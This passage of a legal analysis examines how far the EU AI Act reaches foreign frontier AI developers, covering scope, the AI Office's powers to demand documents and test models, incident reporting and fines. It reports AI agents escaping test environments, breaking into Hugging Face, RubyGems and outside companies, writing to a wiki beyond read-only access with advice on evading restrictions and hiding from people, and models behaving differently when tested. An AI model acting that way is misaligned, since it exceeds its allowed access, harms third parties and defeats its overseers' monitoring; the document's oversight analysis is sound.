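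The developer's best argument comes from the EU's rules on selling ordinary products online. Under these rules, an offer counts as reaching the EU market if the seller targets people in the EU, and a website being visible there isn't enough. A page of model weights in English, with no prices and no European advertising, doesn't obviously target people in the EU.

However, a developer that licenses its model to the whole world is offering it to Europeans too, and can see from the download figures that they have accepted. Most frontier developers that release open weights also seek business customers in Europe. The Commission would probably win a case against one of them. Its case would be harder against a lab that published only in Chinese on a Chinese website, if a stranger then copied the model to a site that Europeans use. Even then, the guidelines' approach to intermediaries suggests that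 the lab should have excluded the EU if it didn't want to be the provider.

Whether the Act covers a foreign developer matters a good deal because, if the developer ignores its duties, often nobody in Europe owes them instead. For AI systems, the Act also places some duties on importers and distributors, but Freshfields notes that these roles don't exist for general-purpose models. A German company that downloads a Chinese model and passes it on isn't its importer. A company also doesn't normally become the provider by adapting a model. The guidelines set a rough threshold for this at a third of the computing used in the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that.

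### A licence that excludes Europeans

A developer can also release a model with a licence that forbids its use in the EU. Under the guidelines, the developer then isn't placing the model on the EU market, provided that it excludes that market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in products for that market. If another company puts the model into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider.

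Such a company would owe the AI Office a description of training data it has never seen and, if the model posed systemic risk, a risk assessment. It would also be breaking its licence. The rule therefore does more to push the model out of lawful use in Europe than to create a gap in the Act.

Meta's licence terms show why it is hard to say how clear an exclusion has to be. The terms for its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that other companies have built on those models. They therefore exclude European developers but leave the European market open. An American company could sell a Llama product in Italy without breaching the terms, and Meta would then have trouble claiming that it had ruled this out. A developer would have a much stronger case if it also banned use by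 end users in the EU and made some effort to enforce the ban.

### A model for chosen partners

Some models are too dangerous, or too expensive to run, for a general release. A developer might give a model with strong hacking skills to forty companies so they can find and fix flaws in their own software.

The definitions require supply in the course of a commercial activity, but not a public release. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. If one of the forty partners is a bank in Frankfurt that uses the model on its own systems, the developer has very probably placed the model on the EU market, even if the bank pays nothing. The developer has not done so if all forty partners are American and use the model only in the United States.

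A multinational partner might give the model to its staff in Europe, so a developer that wants to stay outside the Act would need to forbid this in the contract. The developer could also call the arrangement a test, since Article 2 exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A handful of outside experts trying to break the model would plausibly qualify, but a bank that relies on it for daily security work is not testing it, even if the contract says so.

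### A model that never leaves the company

The hardest commercial case is a model that the developer uses itself but doesn't release. This case matters because the most capable models are often internal. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the labs' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Companies also use internal models to help build the next generation, which the Code of Practice treats as a possible source of systemic risk.

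Several passages suggest that the Act doesn't cover these models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under *Recital 97*, the duties don't apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

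But the same recital provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and lawyers on either side of a dispute could cite the recital in support.

Pistillo finds a more promising route through the rules on AI systems. It has four steps:

1. A frontier lab rarely uses a bare model. It connects the model to tools, code and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
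2. A provider puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for first use, and this includes the provider's own use in the EU.
3. Under *Recital 97*, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

The argument is ingenious and fairly persuasive, but two of its steps are weak. The third rests on a recital, so it is open to the objection that Quintais raises about copyright, as is the exemption for internal processes. The second requires use *in the Union*, and Pistillo concedes that nobody knows how courts will interpret those words. The condition seems to be met if a lab lets engineers in its Dublin office use the model, but the argument fails if only staff in San Francisco use it.

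Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that a company "places on the market" a model it makes available to its own European staff for business use. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, since their examples include a model that a company uses for internal processes. But describing purely internal use as placing a model on the market strains ordinary language. As Pistillo acknowledges, the argument would also erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

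A lab may also have a defence under Article 2, which exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that only runs experiments might qualify, but one that also reviews contracts or writes code for ChatGPT would not.

The Act probably covers an internal model that European staff use for everyday work, or one that a service for Europeans depends on. It probably doesn't cover a model that American staff use in America for research. This leaves a gap in the Act's coverage, which grows as developers rely on unreleased models for more of their research.

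### Models that break out of testing

The dispute over coverage began to apply to real incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Soares writes that in September Google said a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

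The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, has insisted that AI must remain under human direction (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but this does not establish that the Act lets her do anything about a failed test.

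The companies' defence is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) framed the cases as a question of whether the Act covers rogue models at all. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He argued that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

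Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher who sees no consensus among experts, is less categorical. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market or into service. A model that interferes with someone's computers without having gone on the market or into service doesn't fit that design. Gori draws a comparison with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue in its defence that a product left its control against its will. With AI, he says, regulators have to decide whether that defence is enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

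The Commission has offered more than one answer, and they are not equally good.

The Commission also told Soares, more broadly, that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. The Act supports this. Article 55 mentions risks from development, and the duty to notify the Commission of a model over the computing threshold can arise before training has finished, which suggests that the Act already covers the model at that point.

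One way to reconcile this with the exemption for testing is to treat the duties as a condition of eventual release. A developer that puts a model on the EU market must have assessed and reduced the model's risks during development, and it is answerable if it didn't. The duties don't apply to a model that never reaches that market. This reading gives both provisions an effect. Strangely, though, whether a company broke the law in a July test could depend on a decision in October about where to sell the model.

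The lifecycle argument is much stronger if the tested model came from the same large pre-training run as one already on the market. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from such a run, including later versions, as a single model. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model goes on the market. So if a lab tests a new version of a model that Europeans already use, the Commission can argue that the exemption ended when the earlier version went on the market. Scannell's objection is strongest for a model from a new training run.

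The narrower claim rests on a model's effects in the EU. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," a Commission official told Euronews anonymously, but if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market", "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies where the incidents affected the EU, which fits this claim.

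This makes sense as policy, but it has a problem as a reading of Article 2, which refers to placing a model on the market, not to effects on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a company whose model breaks out of a test hasn't supplied it to anyone. The competition cases don't solve this problem, because they show only that the EU may regulate foreign conduct because of its effects, and Scannell argues that lawmakers didn't do so here.

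The official can point to the last sentence of the exemption in Article 2(8), which reads "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". A test that accidentally reaches another company's servers has certainly reached the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a developer runs outside the laboratory to gather data. That definition describes planned trials, and applying it to accidents would mean treating a failed precaution as a type of experiment.

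The Commission could also build a case without relying on the escape theory. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, and for those models they must maintain adequate security and a sound method of assessing risk. A serious escape by any of a company's models may be evidence that its method is poor, and therefore that it neglected duties it undoubtedly has. The Commission would still need to connect the failure in the test to a model on sale, and the company could reply that its testing procedures are separate from its released products.

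Much therefore depends on the facts of each incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. This is uncomfortable in a safety law, because an attack by a model can do the same harm to its victims whether or not the developer has already released the model.

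Article 2(8) still requires developers to follow other EU laws when they test, but those laws don't give the AI Office its powers over frontier models.

Premise 2 is therefore wrong about selling models to Europeans, which is what brings most foreign developers to Europe, and partly right about the work in their laboratories. The Act covers any company that sells a model to Europeans, wherever the company is based, and the Commission has a reasonable argument that the company's duties began while it was training that model. That argument doesn't extend to a new model that the company keeps in the United States, which may be its most capable. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents, the company can argue for its reading of Article 2 in the EU courts, which have not yet ruled on it.

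## What the AI Office can learn about work done abroad

The AI Office has the legal power to test a developer's models, if necessary with the same access as the developer's own engineers. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that the Office can't check what foreign developers tell it, is therefore wrong about the law. It is close to right about what the Office has done so far, because the Office has asked many questions but hasn't announced any tests of models to check the answers.

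### Demanding documents

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. That wording is broad enough to include the logs of a failed test or the minutes of the meeting where managers approved a release. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

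Distance hardly limits the AI Office's power to request information, since a company can send files to Brussels as quickly from San Francisco as from Paris. But the company chooses which files to send in response, and the Office can ask only about things it already knows or suspects.

A letter that OpenAI sent to two members of the US Congress in September shows how little a statement can prove. The members had asked about the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI replied that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, but it didn't provide the logs of the incident. Even if the letter is accurate, readers without the logs can't tell what the agents did or whether the planned shutdown system would have stopped them.

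An answer to the Commission is more reliable than that letter, because the Commission can fine companies that mislead it. If a company lies about how many models escaped, a leak or a lawsuit may expose the lie a year later. The threat of a fine deters vague answers less, because no one could later prove that a company was wrong to call its containment "robust".

### Testing the model

Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself once it has consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this if the documents weren't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can request access through an API or other technical means, "including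 source code".

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of detailed rules from July 2026, makes this power much stronger than it sounds. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider doesn't learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

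An evaluator in Brussels can test a model without visiting its developer, by sending prompts to a computer in Texas and reading the replies. With the weights, the evaluator could run the model on European machines. A developer's location is therefore a fairly small obstacle to finding out what a given model can do.

Remote testing still depends on the company in some ways. The evaluators have to know that they are testing the right model. They can compare a released model's answers with those that ordinary customers get, but an internal model has no public version to compare with. They also have to trust that the logging is off. The Office needs records as well as tests, because a test shows how a model behaves now, while many of the Act's duties concern what a company did earlier, such as whether it assessed the risks before a training run or how quickly it noticed an escape.

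### Premises in California and Hangzhou

When EU competition officials suspect that a company is hiding records, they can arrive at its European office unannounced and copy its files. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act don't let the AI Office enter premises, and such a power would in any case not apply outside the EU.

The Commission can search a Chinese company's office if the office is in Ireland, but it may still not get the documents it asks for. The law firm Sorainen writes that Commission officials carried out an unannounced inspection of Temu, the Chinese shopping platform, in Ireland from 2 to 5 December 2025, under the EU's law on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu didn't cooperate actively and failed to comply with several requests for documents about its IT systems and how it manages its EU business.

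A similar visit to a frontier developer's Irish office might turn up emails and contracts, but probably not much about a training run that people in San Francisco managed. The Act's security duty is also partly physical, and an official in Brussels can't inspect a data centre's physical security through an API.

Learning about work done in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, is harder still. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer could cite that rule against a written request as well as a visit. It could also not reply, in which case the outcome would depend on penalties.

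### The staff

Published figures for the Office's staff differ because they cover different groups. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Agence Europe). Stan's July figure of 36 covers the unit that evaluates frontier models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for two units combined, one for frontier risks and one for regulation and compliance, and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across both in 2027.

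That would make roughly 110. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement it will have to do, and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Some staff seem to agree. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, cites an April Politico report in which AI Office officials described the agency as understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

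Whether 71 people are enough depends on the task. With about two staff per company, they can probably read the replies of thirty-odd companies. Testing takes far more effort. A serious evaluation of one frontier model for one danger, such as help with cyberattacks, can take a specialist team weeks, and developers now release major models every few months. The Office can hire outside experts, but Christoph notes that there are even fewer independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model than there are staff at the Office.

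The shortage would be the same if the developers were European.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got them. Borak (2026) reported for MLex, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests.

The developers didn't all get the same questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, reports that the group of more than 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The group included developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier, informal questions.

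The safety questions went to developers of the "most advanced" models, and not to all of them, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. It asked these developers:

- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

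In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler thinks the Office now expects providers to have finished their preparations, including the paperwork and the appointment of a representative. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and then fine the company if it ignores that one too.

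Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were recipients. The Commission hasn't published a list of who answered in August, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese developers replied. That would be one of the more useful things to know about the Act's reach.

More is public about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both gave the Office documents voluntarily after the summer's escapes. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported these requests on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting that same day on models that escape control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen told the panel that the Office's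 requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by Rapporteur, it asked where the incidents had affected the EU, how many there had been, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc reports that both companies replied.

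These exchanges are partly encouraging for the Act. Two American companies answered a foreign regulator's questions about work in their own laboratories at least twice, even though they have a decent argument that the Act doesn't cover testing. But in November, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the AI Office was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been, apparently because it had no way of its own to count them.

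### Information from insiders and customers

The AI Office can hear from people who work for a developer even if it can't enter the developer's building. When enforcement began, the Office had two channels besides the one for companies that build on a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, and people who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool to report possible violations.

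The whistleblower tool may be the best answer to the problem of distance, because an engineer in San Francisco can use it. The Office could also learn from a tip which document to demand under Article 91. But the engineer takes a considerable risk, because European rules against retaliation don't easily protect someone with a Californian contract and employer. Frontier developers also often pay partly in shares, which gives staff a reason not to hurt the company. The Commission keeps the reports confidential, so there is no public evidence yet of how useful the tool has been.

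### Summaries of training data

The duty to publish a summary of training data is the easiest for outsiders to check, since the summary has to be public. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries five months after the duty began to apply to new models. They used search engines and AI search tools, then looked by hand through model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports.

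The search started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found nothing from any of them. It then went through an index of open-source models. As of 12 January 2026, it had found five documents in all.

To grade these, they broke the AI Office's template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each check scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions carried more weight. One researcher assigned the scores and another verified them. The results went into two overall scores. *Transparency* covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and *usefulness* covers whether people can find and understand it.

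| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document may not belong on the list, because the company didn't label it as the summary that the Act requires. The document follows the template only loosely. Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary for it.

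The good scores also warrant some caution. They come mostly from small or non-commercial projects with little to hide, and Bria says it trains only on licensed material, which leaves it less to disclose. The researchers had only the public documents, so a company that invented a plausible list of sources could have scored well.

Still, the study is strong evidence that the biggest developers ignored a binding duty for months while nobody could punish them. Several had released new models since August 2025, which the duty covered immediately. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. Mistral is a French company watched by French regulators, yet it did no better than the American companies. This suggests that the lack of a penalty explains more of the noncompliance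 than being based outside Europe does.

Disclosure had improved only slightly by late August. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only cursory information about their data or none at all. Some of the August requests went to these companies, and whether they now publish full summaries will be an early test of what a formal request can achieve.

### Incidents that Brussels learned about late

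Two cases at OpenAI show how much the duty to report serious incidents depends on the company.

In May 2026 some of OpenAI's AI systems got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share code written in Ruby. Its operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role in September, and said its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. A Commission spokesperson then told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

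It isn't certain that this broke the law. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be before the duty applies. OpenAI could argue that a cleanup of a few days wasn't serious, but four days of disruption to a service that programmers around the world depend on is hard to call harmless. The Office also can't judge how serious an incident was if it doesn't hear about it.

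The other case began around the same time. OpenAI agents with read-only access to DseWiki, a German programming site, found a way to write to it. According to the research group Nightingale Collective, they made more than 18,000 posts, sharing answers and advice on getting round their restrictions and hiding from people (Benton, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, Euronews). OpenAI knew for weeks before it said anything publicly. It confirmed the incident on 5 September, after the researchers published their findings, and two days later the Commission said it had received a report.

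The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls that date "the whole question", because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It isn't obvious that either deadline applied. OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment (its AI behaving in ways nobody intended) rather than as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an occupied wiki doesn't clearly fit either category.

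A company can leave a strange and worrying event unreported on the ground that it did no measurable damage. The Commission could close much of this gap, without any new power over foreign companies, by stating that a model's escape from its test environment is reportable in itself.

A clearer rule wouldn't help when the company doesn't notice, or notices and keeps quiet. Outsiders revealed the wiki case, and the AI Office played no part in finding it. The European lawmaker Brando Benifei responded by calling on the Office to get access to models and run independent evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting".

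The EU does better in a comparison with the United States. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, while the AI Act may have done, Fortune (2026) reported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover such events. The EU's reporting duty covers some incidents, and reports can come late, but it did lead OpenAI to formally notify the EU of the Hugging Face break-in, which no US law required it to disclose.

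### OpenAI's offer and the talks over Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, the Commission's powers had not yet begun, so it had to ask for voluntary access to models. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos, which had unusually strong hacking skills. European officials wanted to see what the model could do to European networks.

OpenAI moved first in May, when George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, wrote to the Commission and the member states to offer access to a new model that can find weaknesses in software. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May. Landauro reported for Reuters that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access. Anthropic had also just turned down a meeting with members of the European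 Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI looked open and Anthropic evasive by comparison, which was partly fair, but OpenAI's offer also served its own interests. It came a month after the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which brings heavier regulation, and it would put OpenAI's tools into European institutions and utilities. OpenAI was also offering a defensive product on its own terms. Using a model to find holes in one's own network differs from examining the model for dangers with its safeguards removed and the company's logging turned off.

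By June Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, Pisonero Hernández reports. That ended the stand-off in principle, about two months before the Commission could have compelled access. The offer went to the cybersecurity agency, however, and not to the AI Office, which has to judge whether Anthropic complies with the Act. (US export controls, which briefly took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market that same month, are a separate obstacle that a later section covers.)

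The approaching deadline may have helped push Anthropic to make the offer. Regnier had said publicly that once enforcement began, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if needed, and Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, had reminded lawmakers that Anthropic would then fall under her office's jurisdiction. But Anthropic also had other reasons to stay on good terms with European governments, so the episode is only weak evidence that the Act's powers influence developers before anyone uses them.

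### Outside evaluators and checks on computing power

In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, sent an open letter to EU leaders with the support of researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, their main complaint about information is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

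Evaluation results are the easier of these to check. If a developer reports that its model failed to help novices with a dangerous task, an outside team with the same model can repeat the test. The Commission already has the legal power to appoint such a team, but it lacks people who are both able and independent. When it chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but people who know how to test frontier models often learned by working for the labs. The Commission can still appoint experts who have had such contracts, and it will probably need to. It can also directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, most of whom are academics.

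Repeating a test may not show how a model normally behaves, because the model may act differently when it has signs that someone is testing it. This problem gets worse if models are becoming harder to monitor, as the Commission's November questions suggest. Evaluators would then want records of how the model behaves in ordinary use inside the company, and the company holds those records.

The computing power used in training is harder to check, but it is worth checking because the Act's safety duties depend on a figure that the developer reports. An auditor who knew the type of chip, the number of chips and the dates of the training run could tell whether that figure was plausible. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^25 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about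 29 days on 10,000 chips.

Outside estimates based on chip sales or a data centre's electricity use can show that a company had enough chips for a large training run, but not that it used them for one, since it may have been using them to run models for customers. To find out, an auditor needs the operating logs or the cloud company's bills. Article 91 lets the Commission demand records from the model's provider, but it doesn't mention the provider's cloud supplier, which is usually American too. The Commission would have to ask the developer for the bills and try to check independently whether they were complete.

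For OpenAI or Anthropic, such an audit might not reveal much at first, because both openly develop models far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It would be more useful for checking a developer that says its model falls just below the threshold, or for finding a large internal run that a company never mentioned. The AI Office can't request documents about a model it doesn't know exists, but an audit showing that 10,000 chips were used for a month without explanation would at least give it a reason to ask.

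## Whether fines and sales bans work against foreign companies

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, or any order to change or withdraw a model. According to Stanciuc, it hadn't opened formal proceedings either. Premise 4, that the Act's penalties are ineffective, has therefore not yet been tested directly. The best evidence comes from the text of the Act and from European regulators' attempts to punish foreign technology companies under other laws.

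### The power to fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine:

- breaking the Act's rules for these models;
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or giving a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer;
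- not carrying out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is the same for all four, though secondary accounts differ. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. Those figures resemble the ones in Article 99 for companies that mislead national authorities and certification bodies, and they don't apply to the AI Office's requests.

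The difference matters because a lower maximum fine would give developers a reason to hide evidence. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion has a file showing that it skipped a safety assessment. At 1%, hiding the file would cost it at most €500 million, while handing it over could cost €1.5 billion. Under the actual text, hiding the file doesn't lower the maximum. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* also quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Commission doesn't first have to prove that the model was unsafe.

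The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A lab that gives its models away and earns almost nothing could still be fined that much.

The European Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it. Under the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026, the company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total, so a company can't easily escape a fine by answering slowly. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

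The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, lets the Commission charge a company for every day that it disobeys an order. The AI Act does not clearly grant that power, which helps developers. Its Article 101 mentions such periodic payments when it explains how to set an amount, but the paragraph that grants the power to penalize mentions only fines. If a developer ignored an order, the Commission would probably have to start another case.

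The other gap is that the power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's models got into RubyGems in May and Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could argue that EU law doesn't allow a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after that date, such as a poor method of assessing risk or a report that was still missing.

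### A fine for Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. Four quarters at that rate would total $68 billion, 3% of which is just over $2 billion.

The Commission couldn't impose a fine of that size in 2026, because Article 101 bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $5.6 billion and the maximum fine would be about $170 million, which is less than Anthropic now takes in each day.

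A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue. The growth rates Fortune reported imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine $1.5 billion. Deciding in January 2027 instead of December 2026 would therefore raise the maximum about ninefold.

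This assumes that "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law. On that reading, a slow case against a fast-growing company leads to a higher maximum fine, which partly makes up for the delay. For Google, the choice of year matters much less than whose turnover counts. The law firm Freshfields reads the Act as counting the whole group's turnover, so the maximum fine over Google's AI models would be based on all the sales of its parent company, Alphabet, including search advertising. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

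A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's content law, allows fines of up to 6%, and the GDPR allows up to 4%.

### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

Besides fining a provider, the European Commission can request other measures, according to its *Article 93* page. It can ask the provider to take steps to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the European representative. It can also request safeguards against a systemic risk, and ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

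A company that refuses the Commission's request to take a measure can be fined up to 3% of its turnover. But the Commission can't carry out the measure itself. For example, it can't switch off a model that runs in Texas.

Read literally, the AI Act makes it easier for the Commission to remove a model from the market than to have it made safer. The Commission can request safeguards only after its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and the AI Office hasn't announced any evaluations. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". But a court would surely want strong evidence before it upheld a ban, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

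Most cases will probably end in negotiation. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

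A negotiated promise may be more useful than a fine, because it changes how the company handles a model that people are using now. It also suits a regulator with few staff. But the AI Office may accept vague promises because it lacks the staff to negotiate precise ones.

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission's July rules let it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. No other power in this area could stop a dangerous release in time, but this one may not survive a court challenge. The Act required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, and a developer could argue that this does not cover a power to block products.

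### Collecting money from a company abroad

A Commission decision to fine a company is directly enforceable in every EU country under the EU's founding treaties. If the company doesn't pay, the Commission can go to a national court, which applies its ordinary rules for collecting debts. The court can freeze the company's European bank accounts or seize its property. It can also order a customer, such as a German insurer that owes OpenAI for a year of ChatGPT, to pay the Commission instead.

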